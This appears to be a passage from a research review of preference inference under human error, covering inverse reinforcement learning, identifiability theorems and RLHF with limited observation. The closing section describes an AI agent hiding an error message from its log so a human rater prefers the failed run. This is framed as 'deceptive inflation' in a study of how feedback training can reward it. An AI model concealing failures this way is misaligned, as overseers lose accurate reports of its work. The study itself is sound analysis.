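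In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings with two visits to the donut shop, and 54% thought the character preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual margin for a sample this small would be nearer 14 points. The result shows that people don't simply count visits, but it does little to show that most people think the character prefers the cafe.

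All three experiments compare the model's inferences with those of onlookers, who could not know the truth because the characters were fictional. People may share the model's assumptions and make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human inference as a priority.

### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

A closed shop is a fact about the situation. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who brakes on an icy road and expects the car to stop. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to recover beliefs of this second kind. Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that a person gives to ending up in situation s′ after doing a in situation s. The value they see in the action is then

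Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over s′

where R is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. The person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Ordinary IRL sets T to how the world really works and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead start with tasks where R is known and solve for T. They can then use the recovered T to infer what the person wants on tasks where R is unknown.

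The petrol example shows why it helps to know a person's goal. If a guest asks for gin and the man pours from the bottle of petrol, his goal is fairly clear, so the system can conclude that he thinks the bottle holds gin. When he later reaches for the bottle himself, the system has a reason not to infer that he wants to drink petrol.

Demonstrations of a single task are not enough to show what a person believes. If a player presses buttons to reach one target, the system can explain every press by supposing that he thinks every button leads straight there. Demonstrations with several targets rule this explanation out. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that keeps the inferred beliefs close to the truth, which helps when the person's mistakes are systematic and has mixed effects when they are not. The method requires the person's goals and an accurate model of how the world works. It also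 assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given their beliefs and that these beliefs stay the same throughout.

The method did well in simulations where these assumptions held. One simulated user steered a moving dot as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered exactly that belief. Another navigated a grid of 49 squares with scrambled buttons. Ordinary IRL learned the wrong rewards from this user's actions, but learned accurate ones when given the recovered beliefs. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than recovering the beliefs first.

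Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions best fit a slower version of the game. The assistance software estimated where a player expected the craft to go next and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

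The help clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence about what the players believed. The help slowed the craft by 30%, and most people would land a slower craft more easily whatever their beliefs about gravity. The players may also have understood the physics but been unable to react in time. Explaining the physics would not help such players, though it would help those with false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the rules but plan with a simplified version of them.

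Economists use known goals in the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so where they serve can reveal how likely they think each direction is to succeed. Where goals are unknown, economists often assume *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and a system that made it could never discover that the man was wrong about the bottle.

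Doing without any such assumption is difficult partly because there are more unknowns than data. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a complete record of how often someone takes each action supplies only 20 independent numbers (two for each situation, since the three probabilities add up to 1). A table of where they think each action leads from each situation has 300 entries, and the system must also infer what they want.

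### Options the person never noticed

Someone can also choose badly because they overlooked the better option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but she never noticed it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

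The mistake enters through the Boltzmann formula, which divides the exponential for the chosen option by the sum over all the options the person considered. Suppose the robot weighs up two possible shoppers. One cares about packaging and, having seen both packets, buys the flashy one 90% of the time. The other cares about quantity and buys it 10% of the time. If the two were equally likely at first, then seeing the purchase makes the robot 90% confident that she cares about packaging. If it knew she had seen only one packet, it would stay at 50%, since both shoppers would have bought it. And if it thinks there is an even chance that she missed the cheaper packet, the answer is

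(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / [(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)] = 63%

It also becomes more inclined to think that she missed the packet, with a probability of two-thirds instead of a half.

Freedman and colleagues measured what happens when the robot relies on one wrong list instead of averaging in this way. Their simulated person demonstrated the best path she had considered across a grid with patches of lava, and they tried 24 combinations of grid and lists for each kind of error. They measured regret relative to a robot that had the right list. The error usually made no difference to the robot's behaviour. But mean regret was 2.06 when the person had not considered the best path and the robot's list also left out some of the paths she had considered, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything on hers. In the worst cases, the path she demonstrated was the worst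 on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that she wanted to walk through lava.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list of options. This seems sensible, but in the peanut example the long list causes the robot's error. The same happens in another of their tests, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal square. The robot's list had one extra path, which avoided the lava by not going to the goal, and this was enough to mislead the robot badly.

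Averaging over possible lists avoids committing to one, but the number of lists grows very fast. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) encounters this problem when modeling people who act in routines, such as "go to the station", without knowing which routines they have. Even 20 possible routines make over a million possible sets. The paper therefore allows at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 places near landmarks, which leaves about 700 sets. The system can then sample from these, but the model cannot represent a person who has a fourth routine or one that leads somewhere else.

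### Plans that fail

A person may know every relevant fact and still not think far enough ahead. For example, someone may lock themselves out because they forgot, on the way to the door, that they would need the key later. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until a limited budget of steps runs out, follows whatever partial plan they have, and then plans again. The budget varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The search is also noisy, so the person usually, but not always, explores the situation that looks closest to the goal.

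The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each new action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the action. It doesn't have to find the best plan for every goal in advance.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two further kinds of mistake: slips in carrying out an action, and temporary confusion about the goal, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks stacks up "paer". The paper tested its model in a maze with single-use keys and three gems, some behind locked doors. In one sequence, a character uses a key on the first door towards the red gem, leaving no way to open the second. Human observers and the new model both inferred at once that the character wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach. A standard Boltzmann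 model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, because a character who planned perfectly would never have made the red gem unreachable.

Across 16 sequences, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. The model did slightly worse than simpler models when the only mistakes were slips in carrying out a plan, and better when the plans themselves were bad. The observers earned money for identifying the goal that the designers had given the character in the maze, so there was a right answer. But the designers also wrote the character's mistakes, and real people may make other kinds.

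Both planning models assume a short list of possible goals, and Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the person and the observer share the same picture of the environment. Under this shared picture, a character who wastes a key must have failed to think ahead. A real person might instead not have known that keys work only once. They would take the same steps and want the same gem as someone who failed to plan, but they would need to be told how keys work, not reminded to think ahead. The goal is easy to infer here because there are only three gems. When the possible goals are not limited to a short list, behaviour cannot separate wishes from mistakes without some assumption about how the person plans.

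### People who are still finding out what they like

So far, the person has had false beliefs about the world but has known how much they like noodles or donuts. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn what they like by trying things. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person asks for one machine, and the robot pulls either that machine or a different one. The person then sees the payout, while the robot sees only the person's requests.

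The same thing could happen when a woman repeatedly asks her assistant to book a table for lunch. The assistant may choose a different restaurant from the one she requests, and only she knows how the food was. If she already knew her favourite and only occasionally asked for another by mistake, the assistant could book the restaurant she requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret would then stay below a fixed limit, however many lunches there were.

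The same policy can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose her usual cafe serves a good lunch half the time and a new noodle bar serves one 80% of the time, but her first bowl of noodles is one of the bad ones. If she always asks for the place with the better record so far, she never asks for the noodle bar again. The assistant sees her repeated requests for the cafe and keeps booking it. Over 100 lunches, she can expect about 30 fewer good meals than if she had gone to the noodle bar, and neither she nor the assistant has any reason to notice.

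An assistant that understands she is learning can book each restaurant occasionally, less and less often over time, and otherwise book the one she requests most often. Chan and colleagues show that the average regret then shrinks towards zero, provided she asks most often for the restaurant with the best record so far. The assistant gives her experiences she would not have sought out, then relies on her reaction to them.

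Someone who learns badly can be easy to help. If the woman asks for the same place after every good meal and switches after every bad one, she will keep abandoning good restaurants. But the assistant can tell from each request exactly how the last meal went, so it can keep the records for her. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, a player of this kind had a regret of 3.5 when assisted, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone.

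The robot needs roughly the right model of how the person learns. Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner, and for four of them, help from a robot that assumed they already knew their preferences was worse than no help. For three of them, this robot's estimate of the payouts was worse after five requests than before it had seen any. One learner mostly picked the machine with the best record and sometimes picked at random. Help based on the right model gained this learner 2.1 points over 50 rounds, while help that assumed full knowledge lost it 4.0. Every "person" in these experiments was a simple program, and Chan and colleagues say that how real people explore remains to be studied.

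### How much a learner's choices reveal

An observer who cannot intervene can learn only from the choices the learner happens to make. In the film service that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, the observer may learn a viewer's favourite from these choices, but not how strongly the viewer prefers it.

If the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the favourite by copying the viewer's latest choice. The observer then incurs the same regret as the viewer one film later, plus at most 1 for its first guess if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the viewer's total regret after T films is at most √T, then after 10,000 films the viewer's total is at most 100 and the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

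One example is enough to prove that demonstrations can fail to reveal the strength of a preference. Suppose a viewer chooses a thriller every time. They have no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies and horror films are worth 0, but they also have none if all three are worth 1/3. The Euclidean distance between these two reward functions is about 0.82, so any estimate must be at least about 0.41 away from one of them. Observing the viewer choose more thrillers would not reduce that error. If the service then lost its thrillers, the system would have no basis for choosing what to offer instead.

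If the viewer settles into Boltzmann choices instead, the observer can work from the counts. Let p(a) be the share of choices that went to option a. With the rewards fixed to add up to zero, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − the average of log p over all options]

If the viewer chose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, then with β = 1 the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. With β = 2, each estimate would be half that value. The formula is undefined until the viewer has chosen every option at least once.

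Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of this estimate by two terms. One comes from having seen a limited number of choices, and the other from what the viewer has yet to learn. Both terms shrink if the viewer learns fast enough, but both are divided by the share of choices that go to the least popular option. If the viewer picks their least popular kind of film once in a hundred times, the bound is ten times looser than if they pick it once in ten.

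This method requires an odd kind of viewer, one who discovers their tastes and yet keeps choosing horror films 10% of the time, and the observer must know that rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule models a failure to choose the best option, not learning or exploration.

In both settings, the person eventually corrects their false beliefs through experience. A viewer watches thousands of films and finds out each time whether they liked the film. People get similar feedback from choosing lunches, but not from emigrating, which most people do at most once. The man with the petrol also gets no such feedback as long as somebody keeps stopping him before he drinks.

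## Can behaviour alone separate a person's wishes from their mistakes?

Every method in the previous section assumed something about how the person plans, such as that they discount the future hyperbolically or think only a few steps ahead. It would be better to do without these assumptions, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that even in the most favourable case, a large record of behaviour would not be enough to separate the person's wishes from their mistakes.

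Christiano posed what he called the *easy goal inference problem*. A system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this problem was wide open.

Such a table holds far more than any real record. For the man with the petrol, it covers the evening when he reaches for the bottle and the evening when a friend first tells him what is in it and he puts it down. The system still can't find his informed preference just by looking up the rows in which he is told the truth. In some of those rows he is too tired to take it in, and in others a salesman tells him only true facts but leaves out a relevant one. The system can check whether the statements he hears are true, but it can't tell from the table which of his responses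 are good reasoning, because each row records only what he does.

More accurate prediction doesn't separate a person's wishes from their mistakes. A perfect model of an amateur chess player leaves the queen undefended as often as she does. To play better on her behalf, a system must distinguish a queen she lost by mistake from a rook she sacrificed on purpose. Christiano argues that a model of someone's mistakes determines which parts of their behaviour to keep, so it is "the main affair" rather than a refinement to add later. He thought simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

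### Any wish fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function, which together produce the policy π = p(R). The system is given the complete policy π and must infer R.

For any reward function R, even one that gives the highest reward for being rained on, some planner turns R into the observed behaviour π. One such planner, p, produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. All the pairs of planner and reward function that produce π fit the evidence equally well, so under Bayes' rule the choice between them depends on what the system assumed beforehand, as it did in the petrol example.

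Suppose that a woman takes an umbrella to work because she read the forecast for the wrong city. She dislikes getting wet and also dislikes carrying things, so she would leave the umbrella at home if she knew that the day would be dry. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate readings that fit any behaviour, including hers:

| Reading | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | How she chooses |
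|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | Takes it whatever the rewards are |
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |

A system that adopted the indifferent reading would have no reason to help her. With the rational reading it would hand her the umbrella, and with the anti-rational one it would hide it, which happens to be right this morning but would be wrong on every wet morning. None of the readings involves rain. Even the rational one only assigns a 1 to whatever she does in each situation, so it gives the system no reason to offer her a lift or the correct forecast. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, since anyone can build all three readings from the complete table of her behaviour.

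### Hedging and its limit

A system that can't tell which reward function is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how well this can work. If M is the largest regret possible with any policy and any reward function, then every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

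The reason is quite simple. Write J(π) for the return from policy π under the reward function R that makes a regret of M possible, and let "best" and "worst" be the best and worst policies for R, so that J(best) − J(worst) = M. If the system follows π, then

regret under R = J(best) − J(π)

regret under −R = J(π) − J(worst)

These add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst regret in the umbrella case is 2, which occurs when the woman has the umbrella, for a reward of −1, but leaving it would have given her a reward of 1. A system that decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether that reward function, R, or its opposite, −R, is correct, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret. This limit applies only if both R and −R are possible, so a system with some reason to dismiss one of them can do better.

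### Why simpler explanations don't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the same preference doesn't let the system separate a person's wishes from their mistakes. They measure an object's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

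A program can generate the behaviour from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward function, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate readings, so each of those is at most slightly more complex than π. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation of the behaviour.

Suppose the woman's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, each degenerate reading takes 50 more, and a sensible account of her wishes and mistakes takes 300 more. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the sensible account would be less probable than any degenerate reading by a factor of 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵.

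Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer, partly because it has to contain so much detail about error. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted has to include the size of the effect for each product.

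This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. The shortest description of someone's behaviour might itself work by computing their goals and their errors, in which case the sensible account would be barely longer. But it would still be only about as short as the degenerate readings, and one rival always matches it in length. That rival negates both the planner and the reward function, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program, and describes a person who wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it.

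Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. They found that similar tricks get around both.

### Ambiguities that do less harm

IRL also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change how the person ranks policies. A man who walks through the park to a cafe every morning may like the park or the coffee, and the system can find out which when the cafe moves. In principle, watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes this second kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to similar work on people who choose noisily, where combining several environments also narrows down the reward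 function.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the order of all policies the same. Multiplying by a positive number is one. Another is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If a scratch card wins one time in ten, then 10 points for winning and none for losing come to the same as 1 point either way. The remaining one is *potential shaping*, which gives a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back on leaving:

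R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) can be any number assigned to situation s. Arriving at s′ adds γΦ(s′). Leaving s′ one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which becomes γΦ(s′) after discounting, so the two terms cancel.

If people made Boltzmann choices, a system with unlimited data and the right discount rate would be left with only these harmless ambiguities, and would know how the person ranks every policy. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found is different because the right action depends on which explanation is true. Observing the person in a new environment doesn't rule out the false explanations, because a planner that ignores wishes in one environment can ignore them in every other.

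### How much does the theorem rule out?

The simplicity result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of a person is the one-character program "0" and every other account takes many pages. They exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, but this weakness seems minor. Whoever designed the strange language would already need to know the sensible account, and would be giving it to the system in another form.

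More importantly, the theorem concerns only what a system can deduce from behaviour and simplicity. It doesn't show that learning is hopeless once the system assumes a little more. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah, who later worked on this problem, compared it to the problem of induction. Nothing observed so far excludes an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow, yet people predict sunrises well by assuming that the world is fairly simple. Inferring wishes is unusual because assuming simplicity isn't enough, so the system needs a further assumption.

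Weak assumptions rule out two of the three readings. If what people do depends on what they want, the woman is not indifferent to everything. If people get what they want more often than they get the opposite, she is not anti-rational. But neither assumption rules out the perfectly rational reading, which also implies that the man enjoys petrol. To reject it, a system needs a fairly detailed model of how people make mistakes.

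Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to have such beliefs, because they regularly judge one another irrational and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline, hardly anyone would conclude that he wanted to miss it.

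This agreement shows that people have a working solution, but not that the solution is correct. People also don't always agree, as Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence shows. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a system can't settle everything by asking the teacher "was that a mistake?", because the answer may depend on how it asks. It would probably get a reliable answer about the petrol, but a less reliable one about whether someone who works every weekend is making a mistake.

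If the man spits out his drink and shouts "that's petrol!", a system could take this as evidence that he didn't want it. But the shout is also behaviour, and the reading in which he is indifferent explains it as easily as it explains everything else he does. Treating the shout as evidence of what he wanted requires another normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

A system might also learn something from how a person reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she expects to win, so she wants the money. If she ignored the cards and judged by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so she wants to flatter him. Opposite reward functions can produce the same call, but an observer who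 knew how she reasoned could tell which one she had. To learn this from her brain, though, the observer would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards.

### Learning how people go wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn the planner from data if it had some help. They trained a neural network as the planner, to predict what a person will do from a map and a reward function. They then held the planner fixed and adjusted the reward function instead, to find the one that best explained someone's behaviour.

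They assumed in both versions that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. The system used these to learn a model of how the person plans, then used that model to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to rational. The system started with a planning model trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the model and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

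The people were simulated. They moved around small grids on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and most of them had a bias, such as impatience, short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would take them. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward function. These are the averages over 12 kinds of simulated person:

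| What the system assumed or learned | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned both, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learned both, with no such start | 3% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the rational starting point, the system found planners and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were worthless. Shah and colleagues then moved the walls and tested how well each version predicted a rational person's next move. The version with no starting assumption was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. A designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with worthless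 rewards.

Learning the planner introduced errors because the network planned only approximately. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86% and 89%. The exact method also beat the learned planners on people who were biased but not noisy, even though it ignored their biases. It usually did much worse on noisy people, and recovered only 9% of the reward for two kinds of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems will need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

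Tasks with known rewards are also hard to get outside a simulation. In the interview, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone values outcomes in proportion to their probability, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, whatever the person would do with the prize. This provides a known reward to learn from, but only for people who handle probabilities correctly, and whether someone does is one of the things the system is meant to learn.

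Later work found that a known bias can make a person's preferences easier to learn. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better, so a system that knows about the optimism can learn their preference from the mistake. The same study found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors, which shrink as the model improves.

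### How accurate must the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what a system infers about the person's wishes. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans gave several examples in which they cause large ones. In one, a student has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last. A system that assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident by the sixth day that she doesn't care about the paper, because a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. When she does it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the system can explain her behaviour only as noise. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

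Another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples shows why testing predictions may not reveal the problem. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that identifies the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily get fewer days right. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the goal, such as the one for day 100. This seems sensible, but the designer then needs some idea in advance of which predictions those are.

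*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, the error in the model of the person places no limit on the error in the inferred reward. For example, a person who likes either the low end or the high end of a dial turns it to 1, the top of its range from 0 to 1, and the system infers that they like the high end. But suppose that people who like the low end make Boltzmann choices except that they greatly overrate a very narrow range of settings next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the system can infer that a person likes the high end when they like the low end, even though the Boltzmann model is almost exactly right about them.

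As Hong and colleagues point out, this only works because the quirk sits exactly where the data fell. They prove a reassuring result for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The number c reflects how strongly the person's choices respond to changes in reward. If c is 0.1 and the model's error is 0.05, the limit is 1, and halving the error halves the limit. This result roughly requires that, as a reward rises, an option that has lost favour doesn't regain it. That condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

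Their experiments agreed with the hopeful result. In one, they recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then shifted the system's model step by step from near-perfect play towards how these people played, and the inferred reward steadily improved. But the test was easy, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad and each step moved the model straight towards the truth. Researchers improving a model of a real person can't arrange for that. The theory also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, so it doesn't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

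Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected to the way Hong and colleagues measured error. If all the rewards are tiny, two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance based on how reward functions rank policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, 1 means they are reversed, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. By this measure, a wrong value of β does no harm. But if the system is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

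Suppose, for example, a woman can go straight home or stop at a bakery on the way, and she goes straight home. Her true discount rate γ is 0.9, but the system assumes 0.89. It considers a reward function that gives 5 for going straight home, −890 for entering the bakery and 1,000 for leaving it. At the assumed rate, the bakery route is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the reward function correctly predicts that she goes straight home. At her true rate, the bakery route is worth −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, so the same reward function ranks it above going straight home. The system could accept this reward function because it fits her behaviour, and be wrong about which route she prefers.

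Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for slight errors about where actions lead. Their result is relevant to teachers with false beliefs, because someone who is wrong about what their actions do is in effect planning for a slightly different world.

But a reward of −890 for entering a bakery is unrealistic. These are worst-case results, in which a single strange reward function is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration may avoid some of these results. In this example, if the hidden bonus could be at most 10 instead of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate would shift the comparison by at most 0.1, too little to outweigh a preference of 5. It is hard to choose a limit that excludes the strange reward functions but not the true one. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small errors in the model can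 be kept from causing large errors in the inferred preferences, but only if the system already knows something about what people are likely to want.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

If the designer's limit excludes the true reward function, the system would ideally detect this. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's owner wants the cup close to the table and keeps pushing the arm down, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table. An ordinary system would pick whichever item on its list best fits the pushes, even if the fit is poor.

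Their solution is to have the robot infer β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the reward function. If none of the reward functions it considers makes the pushes likely, the best value of β is low for all of them, and the robot treats the pushes as weak evidence.

Suppose the owner can push in four directions, and the robot has a list of two things she might want. The probability that she pushes downward is 5% if she wants the first and 10% if she wants the second. After three downward pushes, a robot with a fixed β is 89% sure that she wants the second. Now suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the list does or doesn't explain her behaviour, and that if it doesn't, each direction has a probability of 25%. After the same three pushes, the robot is 97% sure that the list doesn't explain her behaviour, and only 51% sure that she wants the second.

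The robot can't tell from a low β why its explanations fail, since a careless owner and an owner with an unlisted wish can look the same. Bobu and colleagues also warn that the method works less well as the list grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain something that fits by accident. And the method can't detect a mistake if an item on the list explains it. For example, "likes what is in that bottle" would explain why the man reaches for the petrol.

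## What can comparisons show when the person cannot see everything they judge?

In RLHF, the teacher only has to judge how somebody else did the task, rather than do it themselves. A poor driver can still tell a smooth ride from a frightening one, so the teacher's poor planning and coordination matter less than they do in demonstrations. But people often see only part of what happened, and they judge what they think happened.

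### When the teacher sees everything

Suppose a teacher watches complete recordings of a robot tidying a kitchen and chooses between them by the Boltzmann rule. Turning the rule around gives the difference in return between any two recordings:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)]

With β = 1, a teacher who picks A over B 73% of the time values A about 1 higher than B. If they pick B over C 88% of the time, B is about 2 higher than C, so A is about 3 higher than C. With unlimited comparisons, the system learns every such difference. It can't learn a constant added to all the returns, but that constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's value equally. The rewards for individual moments may stay uncertain, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

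Joar Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2023. The result is about as good as anyone could hope for, but it requires a teacher who sees all of what they judge.

### When the teacher sees only part

Someone who asks an AI agent to set up a computer will probably read a short log of what it did and not the thousands of lines behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a teacher in this position. Let o be what the teacher sees, and let B(s | o) be the probability they then give to each full course of events s. The value of o to them is the average return under those beliefs:

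V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over s

The teacher then makes Boltzmann choices using V instead of G. Their beliefs can be any probabilities, sensible or not. The goal is to learn G, the return the teacher would assign if they saw everything. This is an informed preference only in the sense that it corrects the teacher's picture of what happened, while leaving their reasoning unchanged.

Suppose an agent is asked to install a program. Skipping the task has a return of 0, and a failure with an error message in the log has a return of −2. If the agent suppresses the error message, a failure has a return of −3, because the teacher doesn't find out that something needs fixing. Skipping the task and hiding a failure both leave an empty log.

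A teacher who sees an empty log and assigns probability p to a hidden failure values the log at −3p, so they prefer it to an error message whenever p is below 2/3. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, they value the empty log at −1.5 and choose it over the error message 62% of the time. If they knew the log hid a failure, they would choose it only 27% of the time.

Standard RLHF assumes that the teacher saw everything. It therefore gives a return of −1.5 to both the hidden failure and the skipped task, and the agent learns that suppressing an error message improves a failure by half a point, when it actually makes the failure worse by a whole point. As with the man and his petrol, more comparisons only make the system more confident in this mistake.

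The threshold of 2/3 comes from the formula f/(f + r), where f is the penalty for a visible failure and r is the extra penalty for hiding it. A log that hides the failure looks better to a teacher who thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below this threshold. The threshold rises as r falls, so a teacher who minds being misled less must be more suspicious to prefer an honest log. In an example by Lang and colleagues, a failed installation has a penalty of 5. If hiding the failure adds a penalty of 1, the teacher must think a hidden failure is at least 83% likely before an honest log looks better.

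### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any course of events, let G_obs be the return that the teacher's view of it suggests to them. Lang and colleagues measure the teacher's error in each direction:

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

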